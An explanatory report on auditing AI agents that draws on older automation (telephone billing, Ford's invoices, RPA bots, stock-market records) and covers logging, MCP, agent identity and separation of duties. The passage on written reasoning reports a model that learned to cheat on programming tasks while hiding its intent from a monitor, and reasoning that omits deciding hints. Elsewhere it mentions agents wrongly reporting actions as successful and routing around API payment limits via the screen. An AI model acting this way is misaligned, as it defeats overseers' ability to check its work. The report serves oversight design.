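Identifying the caller was harder to automate than timing the call. The equipment could identify a caller on a private line or a line shared by two customers, but not on one shared by four or more. AT&T also built a centralised version, which started in Washington, D.C., in 1953 and at first could not identify callers at all. Switching and timing were automatic, but an operator had to join the connection, ask for the caller's number and key it in, so the name on the bill depended on the caller's answer.

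### Ford's missing invoice

The telephone exchanges changed the role, the interface and the order of steps together. Ford's redesign of invoice payment, which Hammer made famous, mainly changed the order of steps and who carried them out. Ford had planned only to tidy up its department of more than 500 people, until its managers looked at Mazda, which paid its suppliers with five people. They found that, even allowing for Mazda's smaller size, Ford's department was five times as big as it should have been.

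Ford began paying suppliers when it received the goods instead of when it received the invoice. This reduced document matching and staff, but it also removed two safeguards that Hammer does not discuss. The first was evidence from outside the company, since an invoice is the supplier's statement of what it is owed. The second was a check by clerks who had neither ordered nor received the goods. After the redesign, a payment depended on two records made by Ford's own staff, one by a buyer and one by a clerk at the loading dock.

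In return, Ford could check each delivery at the loading dock, before it owed anything for the goods. But quantity was not one of the three items the computer matched, so Ford presumably paid for whatever number the dock clerk entered. Suppliers would complain about being underpaid but might not report an overpayment. At least one supplier still provided an outside check. It kept printing invoices, compared them with Ford's payments, and then threw them away.

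Hammer gives no figures for wrong or fraudulent payments before and after the redesign. The story also had a commercial use. The management magazine strategy+business recounts that researchers at the consulting firm Index collected examples like Ford's, which became the basis for a new kind of consulting practice.

In another of Hammer's examples, a check moved in the opposite direction, from before a transaction to after it. A manufacturer's purchasing department used to handle every order, including the cheap and unimportant ones that made up about 35% of the total. Processing such an order often cost more than the goods. The company let its operating units buy these items from approved suppliers with a bank credit card. At the end of each month, the bank sent a tape of all the transactions, and the company compared it with its own accounts. The company gave up the chance to stop a bad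 purchase, but it still had a record that the buyer had not produced.

### A tax office and a hospital

Sia and Neo (1997), in *Reengineering Effectiveness and the Redesign of Organizational Control*, studied what happened to such checks across the Inland Revenue Authority of Singapore, the country's tax agency, when it was redesigned. Afterwards, the authority relied more on automation and on cooperation with outside agencies for its controls. It also tailored its controls more closely to each kind of case, made more use of checks late in the process, and judged more of the work by its outcome. They warn that such controls are hard to introduce in an organisation with a long tradition of the older kind.

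Staff in a redesigned process may gain freedom and come under closer watch at the same time. *Business process reengineering, empowerment and work monitoring* (Sia and Neo, 2008) examines this combination at a tax authority in Singapore, using the idea of the Panopticon, a prison designed so that one guard can watch any inmate without the inmate knowing. An earlier paper by Sia and colleagues, also about a tax authority, found that redesign added closer monitoring to the existing structure for routine tasks, while for less routine tasks it gave staff more freedom to decide for themselves as well as closer monitoring.

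That summary comes from Tang, Soh and colleagues' *A Contingency Analysis of Post-Bureaucratic Controls in IT-Related Change* (2000), which directly compares substitution in place with redesign. The two cases were a hospital that had put a new computer system into largely unchanged departments, and a prison service that had rebuilt its procedures, structure and culture along with its system. Both were public bodies doing structured, routine administration. Tang and colleagues expected work to become more visible to managers in both, especially in the prison service, because managers who let staff make more decisions would want some other form of control.

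The paper has results only for the hospital, where supervision changed even though the hospital had bought its system mainly to avoid the year 2000 bug. Of fewer than 30 people interviewed, 17 gave evidence that work had become more visible or easier to track, and two gave evidence of the reverse. The new system recorded who had made each transaction and when. Managers could see audit trails and workloads immediately instead of at the end of the month. Departments could see each other's data, and a mistake in one step showed up in the next. The hospital had not planned most of this, since it had little time or money for anything beyond keeping its daily work going.

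The hospital also lost some oversight. The old system had led staff through a fixed sequence of screens, while the new one let them choose, so the accuracy of the data depended more on their judgement. Wards began to admit patients themselves without sending a form to the admissions department, which reduced waiting but meant that fewer people handled each admission. Because the hospital could pay for only a limited number of customised reports, some managers lost their reports on staff performance and went back to tracking it by hand.

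Of these cases, the hospital is the best evidence that a company can get better records without changing its departments. But the interviews were about people's impressions, and the improvement came from replacing the underlying software. A drop-in agent that works through an old system's existing screens would not improve the records in this way.

### Software that worked the clerk's screens

Robotic process automation (RPA), which many large organisations adopted in the 2010s, left the old systems in place. An RPA "bot" is a script that operates software through the screens made for employees. It might open an email, copy an invoice number into a form and press "submit". The script does part of the clerk's job, while the interface and the order of steps stay the same. Among earlier technologies, RPA is the most similar to a computer-use agent.

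A clerk who types invoices also notices oddities, such as an unfamiliar address for a familiar supplier. A bot only follows its script, and it repeats mistakes as quickly as it does correct work. Organisations had to replace the clerk's attention with logs, exception reports and regular reviews of the scripts. They also had to decide which account a bot should use, who could change its script, and who would close its account when it was no longer needed.

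These controls can lapse even when an organisation has written them down. In August 2023, the inspector general of the General Services Administration, which handles property and purchasing for the US government, published an audit of the agency's own bots. The agency had not followed its security requirements for checking that the bots were working safely and properly. When managers fell short of the requirements, they removed or changed them. The agency had not consistently updated the security plans for the systems that bots could enter. It also had no procedure for removing retired bots' access, and some kept it longer than needed. The bots were using familiar software, and the agency's failures were in keeping track of that use, not in seeing what was on the screen.

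### Stock markets: records after the crash

On the floor of the New York Stock Exchange, a dealer called a specialist ran the trading in each stock. Brokers brought their orders to the specialist's post, so one person could see much of the buying and selling and question anything odd. In 1976, the exchange began sending small orders to the post electronically. Brokers no longer had to carry those orders across the floor, but the specialist still handled the trades.

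The larger change came in the 2000s, when computers came to match most buyers and sellers and trading spread across many competing venues. The New York exchange's share of trading in its own listed stocks fell from 79% in January 2005 to 25% in October 2009, according to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets. Each venue had detailed electronic records of its own trades, but nobody could see the trading in a whole stock as the specialist had.

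On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones share index fell by almost 1,000 points and recovered much of the loss within minutes. Records were plentiful, but the SEC and the futures regulator needed nearly five months to publish a full account. They had to assemble data from many exchanges and firms before they could put events in order. In their report, they gave a central role to an automated program selling about $4.1 billion of futures contracts. The program set its pace by trading volume, regardless of price or time. In 2015, US authorities also charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to the crash through orders he meant to cancel.

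In November 2010, the SEC adopted the market access rule, which requires brokers that send orders directly to an exchange, or let customers do so, to have automatic controls. These controls must block an order before it reaches the market if it exceeds a set financial limit or looks like a mistake. No person could check orders as fast as they are sent, so the rule puts the check inside the process, as Hammer recommended.

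A year after the rule took effect, the broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after an incomplete software update. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, a technician failed to install new trading code on one of eight servers, and nobody reviewed the work. When the market opened on 1 August 2012, orders reaching that server activated old code that Knight had stopped using years earlier. In about 45 minutes, Knight made some four million trades in 154 stocks.

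Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails about the error before trading began, but the firm had not designed them as alerts, and staff did not act on them. While trying to fix the problem, staff made it worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. The account in which the unwanted shares piled up had a limit, but no automatic control enforced it.

In July 2012, the SEC ordered the exchanges to build the Consolidated Audit Trail, a single database for reconstructing events afterwards. It tracks every order in US stocks and options from origin to execution or cancellation. The SEC approved a detailed plan in 2016. The exchanges replaced their first contractor in 2019, brokers began reporting in 2020, and the part covering customers and their accounts took until 2024. The budget for 2025 was close to $250 million, several times the running costs predicted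 in 2016.

By then the dispute was over whether the record justified its cost and the risk to privacy. In February 2025, the SEC stopped requiring brokers to report the names, addresses and birth years of individual customers. Investigators could still follow a customer through a code, but they would have to ask a broker for the customer's identity. In July 2025, a federal appeals court threw out the SEC's arrangement for sharing the database's costs. The database continued to operate while the SEC reconsidered its scope and funding.

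### What carries over to AI agents

The most useful lesson for a company replacing a clerk is that people supervise work in ways their job descriptions don't mention. Telephone operators made billing records as they connected calls, and specialists noticed unusual trading while they matched orders. An AI agent put into the same job can complete every listed task and still leave out this supervision. Redesign gives a company a reason to look for it, because the company has to examine the whole process. But Ford's redesign removed outside evidence that the old process had contained, and the stock markets had no shared record for years after they became electronic.

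These histories are a poor basis for choosing between the two arrangements. The hospital got better audit trails without reorganising, while the agency with RPA bots kept its existing screens and lost track of access. The stock markets went through a thorough redesign, but regulators demanded a full record only after a crash. Oversight depended more on what was recorded, who could read it and whether anyone could act on it than on whether the process was old or new. There are only a few cases, though, and several became well known because something went unusually well or badly.

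The comparison with AI agents is weakest on how the steps are chosen. A mechanical switch made the connection that the caller dialled, and an RPA bot followed its script. Even Knight's runaway server was executing code that someone had written, so investigators could read the code to work out why it behaved as it did. An AI agent works out its own steps, so an auditor can't learn how it handled a particular invoice by reading its instructions.

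Deciding in advance what to record is also harder with AI agents. AT&T's engineers could fit a call into a few rows of punched holes because they knew every fact a bill would need. A company can log an agent's payments the same way, but a disputed payment may depend on an email the agent read or a document it decided not to open. The company needs a much fuller record, and someone has to be able to find the relevant part of it.

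An agent is easier to put into an old process than a mechanical switch was because it can adapt, but adapting can also hide a problem. If a supplier field disappears from a form, an RPA bot will often stop, and someone has to find out why. An agent may instead use another field that seems to serve the purpose. The payment then goes through on time, and the change may go unnoticed until an audit.

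## What screen agents and API agents leave on record

An auditor investigating a wrong payment has to start from the agent's records, which depend largely on the interface it used. An agent that works through screens leaves a record of clicks and screenshots, while one that works through APIs leaves commands and replies, even when both have the same role and follow the same steps in the same order.

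### How each kind of agent acts

A computer-use agent works in a loop. It receives a screenshot, chooses an action such as clicking a particular point, requests that action, and receives a new screenshot showing the result. The customer's own program carries out each request and reports back, so the AI model never operates the computer directly. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, a guide for developers who want Claude to control a desktop, lists 17 actions that the model can request, including clicking, typing, scrolling and zooming in.

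The agent may not look at the screen after every click. Claude can request several actions together, such as a click, some typing and a screenshot, and the customer's program performs them in order until one fails. Only a screenshot or a zoom has to return a picture. For a click, the program can answer "OK", which confirms that it clicked but not that the click worked. Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes carries on as if an action had worked, and suggests telling it to take a screenshot after each step. If a person has to confirm important actions, the program must ask before each one, because a single batch can complete a whole transaction.

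An API agent sends a named command with arguments, which are the details the command needs. Each argument has a type, such as a number for a quantity or a date for a deadline, and the service can reject anything else. The service carries out the command and returns a reply with a label on each value. An agent that asks for a delivery record gets the order number, date and quantity, but no picture of the page where a clerk would have read them.

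Without a common standard, developers would have to connect every agent to every service separately. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024 to avoid this. A company that wants agents to use its software sets up an MCP server, which offers a list of tools. Under the MCP specification, each tool has a name, an optional description and a schema for the arguments it accepts. The agent picks a tool and sends its name and arguments to the server, which returns the result. By July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), developers were downloading MCP software kits more than 400 million times a month, a fourfold increase that year.

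A revision that month changed what the requests contain. Previously, an agent opened a session and the server gave it an identifier to attach to all later requests. Now each request is self-contained and includes details of the application that sent it. A server that has to keep information between calls, such as the contents of a half-filled shopping basket, can issue an identifier that the agent passes back as an ordinary argument. The Model Context Protocol (2026) team presents this as making the information visible to the model instead of hiding it in the connection, but it also makes the information visible to anyone who reads the calls later.

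The revision standardizes the field names for trace context, a set of identifiers that programs pass along with a request so that related calls can be linked. If every program passes them on, a monitoring tool can follow one payment from the agent's application through the MCP server to the systems behind it. But a correctly formed request can still pay the wrong supplier, and Zhu and Cai point out that MCP doesn't establish that a tool is safe or that a successful call did what the user wanted.

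### One invoice, two records

Take the earlier invoice for 120 valves, of which the warehouse counted only 100, and suppose each valve costs $45. The agent enters 100 valves and sends a payment of $4,500 to the approver. Its record might look like this, with the replies after the arrows:

| | Screen agent | API agent |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the delivery | `screenshot` → image 411 | `get_delivery(order: "PO-7731")` → `received: 100` |
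| Select the quantity box | `left_click(418, 362)` → OK | Not needed |
| Enter the quantity | `type("100")` → OK | Not needed |
| Submit the payment | `left_click(871, 655)` → OK | `create_payment(invoice: "INV-2208", quantity: 100, amount: 4500)` → `payment: "PAY-9917", status: "awaiting approval"` |
| Check the result | `screenshot` → image 412 | Already in the reply |

An auditor who searches for PAY-9917 finds the API agent's call, along with the invoice, the quantity and the amount. The same search of the screen agent's record finds nothing, because the payment number exists only as pixels in image 412. To learn what the agent clicked at (871, 655), the auditor has to open image 411 and find that point. The auditor also needs to know the size of the image the model received, because developers often shrink screenshots to fit the model's limits, and the click coordinates refer to the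 smaller version.

| Question | Screen agent | API agent |
|---|---|---|
| What changed? | The auditor must read the images or consult the accounting system | The call and its reply contain the answer |
| What did the agent see? | The images, if the company kept them | The replies, if the company kept them |
| On whose authority? | At most, an account name on the screen | The service can log the account, but not always the person behind the request |
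| Why 100 and not 120? | The auditor must infer the reason | The auditor must infer the reason, but the delivery figure is easy to find |

The authority for an action is hard to establish from either record. TinyFish, a company that builds web agents, notes that an MCP call carries a name, arguments and a result, but has no standard place for organisational context. A company could put an approval number in the optional metadata, but other companies' software would not be able to interpret it.

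The accounting system may keep its own log, which shows both payments the same way, as an account entering $4,500 at 9:14. For the screen agent, this log is often the quickest way to find out what changed. The auditor then has to match the entry to the agent's clicks by time, which is harder if several agents share a login.

### Watching live and searching later

Researchers disagree about which kind of agent is more transparent. *API Agents vs. GUI Agents* (Zhang, He and colleagues, March 2025), a comparison by Microsoft researchers, favours the screen agent. It uses transparency to mean how clearly a user can observe the agent carrying out a task, and describes the screen agent as "Step-by-step, visually traceable" and the API agent as "Often hidden, back-end driven". When a screen agent schedules a meeting, the user can watch it open the calendar and fill in the form, and can step in if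 it picks the wrong day. An API agent creates the event with a single call, and the user typically sees only the outcome.

Zhu and Cai come close to the opposite view in their 2026 survey. They consider a typed call easier to inspect because it names the operation and the service can check who is calling, validate the arguments and record the request. What a click does depends on timing, window layout and the hidden state of the application. If an accounting system has two invoices open in separate tabs, a click on "Submit" pays whichever is in front. If a notification appears just after the screenshot, the agent may press a button in the notification instead, and the log will contain the same coordinates either way.

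The two positions mostly don't conflict, because they concern different kinds of oversight. Zhang and colleagues have in mind a user watching the agent work, who can follow it more easily on a screen. Zhu and Cai are concerned with checking what the agent did against evidence, and an API agent is easier to audit that way. Neither group measured how well people follow the two kinds of agent, so both positions rest on reasoning about how the interfaces work.

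Watching an agent live also takes about as long as the work, so few companies could do it for every transaction. An agent that handles 50 invoices a day and takes 12 screenshots of each produces 150,000 images in a working year of 250 days. Searching them by hand for the payments to one supplier would be impractical. Software can read text from the images, but it may misread some of it, and it has to work out which number is the amount and which is the invoice number.

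A company can make an API agent easier to watch by turning its calls into sentences such as "Entered 100 valves against invoice INV-2208". This is simple because the facts in each call are already labeled. What Zhang and colleagues call hidden therefore depends partly on what the company chooses to display, and that is easier to fix than a record made of pictures.

One advantage of screenshots for an auditor is that they preserve things nobody thought to record. If the payment page had a banner warning that the supplier had changed its bank details the day before, the screenshot shows it. An API reply contains only the fields its designers included. If recent changes to bank details are not among them, neither the agent nor the auditor will learn about the change from that call.

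### How much software agents can call directly

A company can choose between the two interfaces only if its software has an API for the job. Peng (2026), in *Agent-Callable Feature Coverage*, listed 1,299 things people can do with 30 well-known products, such as exporting a video. Official programmatic interfaces fully covered 71.5% of these and partly covered 16.5%. The remaining 12.0% were available only on screen. Developer tools and business software generally had the best coverage, and creative tools had the worst.

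Software may let an agent call a function without offering much control over how the agent uses it. Peng also scored each capability from 0 to 3 for how safely an agent could use it. The top score required features such as human confirmation, ways to recover from mistakes, and audit trails. Of the 1,143 capabilities with at least a partial API, only 11.7% earned it, and 43% had no safety features beyond logins and limits on what an account may do. QuickBooks Online, an accounting product, scored 0.54 overall on a scale from 0 to 1, close to the median of 0.55. The code-hosting service GitHub scored highest, at 0.79, and the video editor CapCut scored lowest, at 0.04.

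Peng found that APIs in business products covered individual operations well, but that people often had to configure multi-step approvals on screen. An API agent might therefore enter payments easily but be unable to call the part of the software that holds the rules for approving them. That may be good for security, but a log of API calls will not show a change to those rules.

Documentation also matters. In a test on ten open-source systems, agents using APIs completed 56 of 58 tasks with a full reference guide, and 50 when Peng reduced the guide to a list of commands. An auditor would presumably need the full guide too, since a command's name doesn't always show what it did.

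One expert coder scored the products. Peng published the evidence for every score but did not test whether a second coder would agree. All the products had public documentation, so coverage is probably lower in the older or custom-built systems that many companies run. An accounting system can restrict an account and log its entries whether a person or an agent is clicking, so Peng goes too far in arguing that a screen agent works outside the software's permissions and audit trail. However, the system usually doesn't link the entry to the agent's run.

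### Mixed interfaces

Because APIs don't cover everything, many agents will use both APIs and screens, and their records will be harder to interpret. Some vendors put an API in front of software that people normally operate by hand. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an accounting program in which one command, `GenerateReport(startDate, endDate)`, replaces a series of menus and dialog boxes. Such an API may still work through the old screens underneath.

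When an API wrapper works by clicking through screens, the log contains the command and the reply but not the clicks in between. If an update moves a button, the wrapper may press the wrong one, and a reply of "done" may mean only that the script reached its last line. This log is as easy to search as any other API log, but it's weaker evidence unless the wrapper saves screenshots or checks the result in the database.

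Hybrid agents switch between APIs and the screen. UFO, a Microsoft system for operating Windows programs, uses a program's API if there is one and the screen otherwise. In another example from Zhang and colleagues, a bank's system checks a loan applicant's credit score through an API and then updates the customer's file through a web page. An auditor could search the record for the score but might have to look at a screenshot to see what the agent wrote in the file.

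Zhu and Cai recommend applying the same rules and record-keeping to both interfaces, because otherwise the fallback becomes a way around the controls. A company might block API payments above $10,000 without realising that its agent can enter a larger one on the screen. The agent might get an error from the API and try the screen instead, without intending to evade the limit.

An agent can also write a program that makes many calls at once. Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* describes an agent checking whether 20 employees have kept to their budgets. Calling the tool directly takes 20 rounds and puts thousands of expense items into the model's context, the text it works from. A program written by the agent can do all 20 lookups faster and return only the employees who overspent. In one of Anthropic's internal tests, with 75 project-management tools, this approach cut billed input by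 about 38% without reducing accuracy.

An agent checking invoices might write a program that compares 50 of them with the delivery records and prints the three that do not match. If the program wrongly treats a missing delivery record as a match, the agent cannot notice the mistake among the other 47 invoices, because the model sees only the three that were printed. A trace of what the model read and wrote would contain the program and its three lines of output, but none of the individual comparisons. This could be common, since agents in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* wrote programs for nearly every task.

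The company can still capture the missing steps if it records them in the right place. In Anthropic's system, each call from the program goes to the customer's application, labelled with the run that produced it, so the application can log all 50. If an agent's program contacts other services directly, the only records of the individual calls may be in those services' logs. If the company keeps the exact version of the program that ran, an auditor can also read the rule it applied to every invoice, much as investigators could read Knight Capital's code.

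### What companies log

OpenTelemetry is an open project whose formats many monitoring tools share. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* sets out a common format for recording what AI systems do. OpenTelemetry divides a trace into spans, each a timed record of one operation. For a tool call, the only field always required is the type of operation. The conventions recommend adding the tool's name and an identifier for the call, while the arguments and the result are recorded only if someone turns that on.

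A company that follows these defaults would record the valve payment as `execute_tool create_payment`, with a time and an identifier but without the supplier, quantity or amount. The API agent's main advantage, a record that reviewers can use to answer questions immediately, therefore depends on a setting. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* attributes include an identifier and a name for the agent, but the fields for a tool call don't include one for the person who authorised it.

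OpenTelemetry leaves out instructions, inputs and outputs by default because they are often large and sensitive. Storing them can be expensive, regulations may restrict it, and the engineers who maintain a system may have no right to read its users' data. For systems in everyday use, OpenTelemetry suggests storing the content separately and putting a reference to it in the span. This would also suit an auditor if the company keeps the content as long as the reference. Monitoring tools may also save money by keeping only a sample of spans, which is enough to find out why a system is slow but may not include the disputed payment.

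These conventions were still under development in August 2026, according to TrueFoundry, which sells software for running AI systems. Model Context Protocol (MCP) developers are phasing out the protocol's own logging feature and now recommend OpenTelemetry for structured records. Under the protocol, applications should log their use of tools for auditing but don't have to, so two companies that use the same tools may end up with very different records.

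Screenshots are the main record-keeping problem with screen agents. Anthropic leaves customers in control of the screenshots, clicks and keystrokes, including how long to keep them. Disk space is a minor expense, since the 150,000 screenshots from a year of invoices would take up 45 gigabytes if each were 0.3 megabytes. Processing them is more of a burden. Each screenshot uses roughly 1,000 to 1,800 tokens (the units of text or image data that models process), so developers may remove old ones from long conversations to stay within the model's limits. A company that keeps the conversation as its only record would lose those screenshots.

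Privacy is harder to deal with because a screenshot captures everything visible, which might include another supplier's bank details or a colleague's message about sick leave. A company can mask an account number in an API reply because the number has a label, but in a screenshot, software has to find the number first. Anthropic's guide tells developers to put the username and password in the prompt if Claude has to log in, so a complete record of the prompts would also contain passwords. Deleting screenshots after 30 days would limit these risks, but the company would have none to check if it discovered six months later that somebody had changed a supplier's bank details.

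### Written reasoning as evidence

Clicks and calls don't explain why the agent paid for 100 valves instead of 120. The agent's written reasoning might, but experiments have found that such reasoning often omits what influenced a decision. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%.

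Both models are now old, and a quiz differs from office work, so these percentages may not apply to a current invoice agent. But they do show that reasoning can look complete while leaving out the deciding factor. An invoice agent could write a sensible paragraph about delivery records when it had actually followed a line in the supplier's email.

Written reasoning can still help find problems. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used one AI model to check whether a second was cheating on programming tasks. The monitor caught about 95% of the cheating when it could read the second model's reasoning, compared with 60% when it saw only the actions. But when they trained the second model to avoid suspicious reasoning, it learned to keep cheating without writing down its intention. A company can therefore use the reasoning to decide which payments to investigate, but clean reasoning doesn't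 prove that a payment was sound.

The company may not have the model's full reasoning. According to Anthropic, the models that support its current computer-use tool leave out their reasoning text by default. Developers can ask for a summary, which helps them spot mistakes but leaves the auditor a step further from what the model was doing.

An auditor can check some of the agent's reasoning against the rest of the trace. If the agent wrote that it had confirmed the delivery, the trace should show a `get_delivery` call before the payment. Software can run this check on every payment in an API log. With a screen agent's record, a person or a program has to find a screenshot of the delivery page and read the number on it.

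Finding the call proves that the agent looked up the delivery, but not that the delivery figure decided the payment. To test that, the company can use Chen and colleagues' method and change one input. If it has kept the original replies, it can rerun the case in a test system with 120 valves delivered and see whether the agent pays for 120. It would need to repeat the test several times, because an agent may not act the same way twice. It would also need the same version of the model, which the supplier may have withdrawn.

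## Accounts, separation of duties and audit rules

Every log entry names an account, and an auditor has to trust that the name is right. If an agent borrowed the login of a clerk called D. Kaur, the log can't show which of them entered PAY-9917, the valve payment. The company can't hold Kaur responsible for the payment or clear Kaur of it. It can't work out the agent's error rate either, because the agent's payments and Kaur's own look the same. The same problem arises if the agent uses an API, since it can borrow a person's API key as easily as a password.

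### Whose name the log shows

A company can let an agent sign in in several ways:

| How the agent signs in | Name in the log | What an auditor still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| With the clerk's login | `D. Kaur` | Whether Kaur or the agent acted |
| With an account that all agents share | `ap-bots` | Which agent acted, and for whom |
| With its own account | `ap-agent-3` | Who asked for the work |
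| With its own account, on Kaur's behalf | `ap-agent-3 for D. Kaur` | Whether Kaur wanted this particular payment |

An internet standard, OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, has covered the last arrangement since 2020. It distinguishes impersonation, where a program becomes indistinguishable from the user, from delegation, where the program keeps its own identity. Under delegation, the agent presents a token, a temporary digital pass with one field for the person and another for the program acting for them. If the agent hands part of the work to a second agent, the token can list both. But the accounting system has to copy both fields into its log. If it copies only the first, the auditor will again see only the name "D. Kaur".

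An agent with a borrowed login also gets all the clerk's permissions. Gong, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Secure and Efficient Access Control Framework for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* that computer-use agents have permissions comparable to their users', which violates the principle of least privilege. Under that principle, nobody should have more access than a task needs. Kaur may have permission to change suppliers' bank details because the need comes up twice a year. The agent never needs to do this, but it might do so in response to a fraudulent email. If the agent has its own account, the company can leave that permission out.

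Account permissions usually allow or forbid an action regardless of the circumstances. Asking a person to confirm each sensitive action is more flexible, but Gong and colleagues warn that frequent prompts tire people into approving without thinking. Their alternative, CSAgent, checks each action against rules that depend on the situation. For example, a rule might let an agent delete a file only if the user had named that file. When an agent operates a computer through its screen, CSAgent identifies the function a button triggers and applies the rule to that function. In tests covering screens, APIs and typed commands, CSAgent blocked more than 99% of attacks, but the agents' usefulness fell by about 9%.

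Commercial products now offer separate identities too. According to its launch announcement, OpenAI's Frontier platform gives each AI coworker its own identity. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID lets a company register agents in the same directory as its staff and name a human sponsor for each. Some office software accepts only human users, so Microsoft can also give an agent a user account with a mailbox. The agent's account then looks much like an employee's, but the directory records that it belongs to an agent.

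### Digital employees at BNY

The bank BNY, formerly Bank of New York Mellon, has taken this furthest in public. Finextra's *BNY to give AI-powered 'digital employees' their own emails* describes an early stage, when dozens of agents had their own logins and direct managers. Some cleaned up code and others validated payment instructions. BNY confined each copy of an agent to a narrow team so that it could not access too much information. Axios' *This Wall Street bank has over 100 "digital employees"* (2025) reports that by October 2025 the agents also had email addresses and performance reviews. InvestmentNews' *BNY, Goldman double down on tech with 'digital employees' and AI agents* (2026) counted 134 agents and about 48,100 people at the bank in February 2026.

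BNY puts AI agents in human roles but gives them their own accounts, which keeps the familiar line of responsibility without recording an agent's work under an employee's name. One agent answers clients who ask why a payment has not settled. According to Microsoft's *The making of a Frontier Firm*, it reads the message, judges how urgent it is, collects records from several systems and drafts a reply, which waits in a queue for a human manager to check. A junior employee's draft would go through the same check.

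Microsoft also reports that payment validations that once took five or six minutes now take under 30 seconds, and that open payment investigations have dropped by nearly 80%. Microsoft is publicising a customer's success, and these figures measure speed and backlog, not how well anyone checks the work. A manager who reviewed every validation would have seen 10 to 12 an hour at the old pace, but would see at least 120 at the new one. Naming a manager makes clear who is responsible, but that manager may not have time to review the validations.

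### One model in both jobs

Suppose the company in the invoice example gives the clerk's job to one agent and the approver's job to another, each with its own account. The form still carries two names, and the software will confirm that no account approved its own payment. But if the same model runs both agents, the second may misread an invoice the same way the first did.

The agent in the earlier example handles 50 invoices a day, or 12,500 a year. Say it gets 2% of them wrong, which makes 250 bad payments. An approver who misses 20% of errors, whatever caused them, lets 50 through. Now replace the approver with an agent that is just as good, except that it repeats a share *s* of the clerk agent's mistakes. The share of errors it misses is

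*s* + (1 − *s*) × 0.2

If *s* is 0.5, the approver misses 60% of the errors, and 150 bad payments go out, three times as many as before. If *s* is 1, all 250 go out, but the approval log would look the same in every case.

These numbers are invented, but models do share mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared hundreds of models and found that, on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Buying the second agent from another vendor therefore helps less than it seems to, and both agents may even run on the same model. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, examined 30 prominent agent products and found that nearly all relied on the GPT, Claude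 or Gemini families. HubSpot's agents run only on OpenAI models, so a company that used ChatGPT to check their work would have two suppliers but still depend on one family of models.

Deliberate fraud is a greater worry, because separation of duties exists partly to stop one dishonest person from stealing money alone. If the clerk agent accepts a forged letter about new bank details, an approver agent running on the same model will probably accept it too. An insider who can edit both agents' instructions can start and approve a payment without logging in to the accounting system. The company therefore has to separate control of the agents as well as their accounts, so that nobody can change both agents.

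A company that keeps a human approver avoids most of this, as long as the approver checks the delivery record and not just the agent's summary of it. In the rebuilt process, the approver sees only the exceptions. If these make up 8% of invoices, the approver reviews 4 a day instead of 50, so an hour a day allows 15 minutes for each instead of 72 seconds. A persuasive email also has no effect on the matching rule.

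Nobody looks at the other 46 payments, so the separation of duties has to come from the documents. A buyer writes the order, the warehouse counts the goods and the supplier sends the invoice, so a false payment goes through only if at least two of those records are wrong in the same way. This protection disappears if one agent writes both the order and the delivery record. It also depends on who can edit the rule, because an employee who can raise the permitted difference from $5 to $5,000 has in effect approved every payment within that range. For routine invoices, a fixed rule with a person reviewing the exceptions is a better safeguard than two copies of one model, because it relies on independent records and few people can change the rule.

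### Amazon, Perplexity and an agent that looked like a customer

An employer can decide how an agent signs in to its own systems, but the operator of an outside website may not know that a visitor is an agent. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over this in November 2025. Perplexity's browser, Comet, has an optional assistant that shops on the user's instructions. It sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which send back its next steps. According to the law firm Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), Amazon alleged that the assistant was entering customers' password-protected accounts without identifying itself as an AI agent. *Tool or Intruder* (2026), from the law firm Ropes & Gray, explains that Perplexity had declined to use a user-agent string (text that tells a website what kind of program is visiting) that would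 have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant.

In March 2026, a district court ordered Perplexity to keep its assistant off Amazon. The Ninth Circuit appeals court soon paused the order and threw it out on 4 August. The case concerned the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, which punishes whoever "accesses" a computer without authorisation. The judges reasoned that only the customer's browser communicated with Amazon's servers. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) quotes their conclusion that "[i]t is the user who 'accesses' Amazon's computers", with the assistant's help. On the court's reading, the law is about access by a person, and the assistant is a tool, however advanced.

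On 10 September the court rejected Amazon's request for the full court to reconsider, leaving the August ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Amazon had also just blocked Muse, Meta's personal agent. Amazon says Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details, while Meta says Muse can use people's passwords without seeing them (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026).

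The August ruling settles who "accesses" a website under the anti-hacking law and its Californian counterpart, but only for a system built like Comet. Ropes & Gray note that the result could differ if an agent's own servers connected to the website directly, and that website owners can still enforce their terms of service. The ruling doesn't change Amazon's records, in which an agent's visit can look like a customer's. If a customer later denies placing an order, those records may not show whether the customer or the assistant placed it. A supplier has the same problem when another company's drop-in agent uses the supplier's ordering site through an employee's browser.

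### What agent products disclose

Amazon's problem is common. Staufer and colleagues found no documented policy of disclosing by default that the user was an AI in 21 of the 30 products they studied. Seven products published stable user-agent strings and network addresses that a website could check, while six used strings like those of the Chrome browser and ordinary local addresses, so their traffic looked human. Only ChatGPT Agent attached a cryptographic signature to each request, which a website can check with a key that OpenAI publishes to confirm that the request came from ChatGPT Agent. The signature doesn't prove that the user's employer had authorised the purchase.

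For monitoring, the picture was mixed:

| What the public documentation showed | Products out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Detailed action traces with visible reasoning | 10 |
| Summarised reasoning without detailed tool traces | 6 |
| No usage monitoring, or only a notice at the usage limit | 12 |
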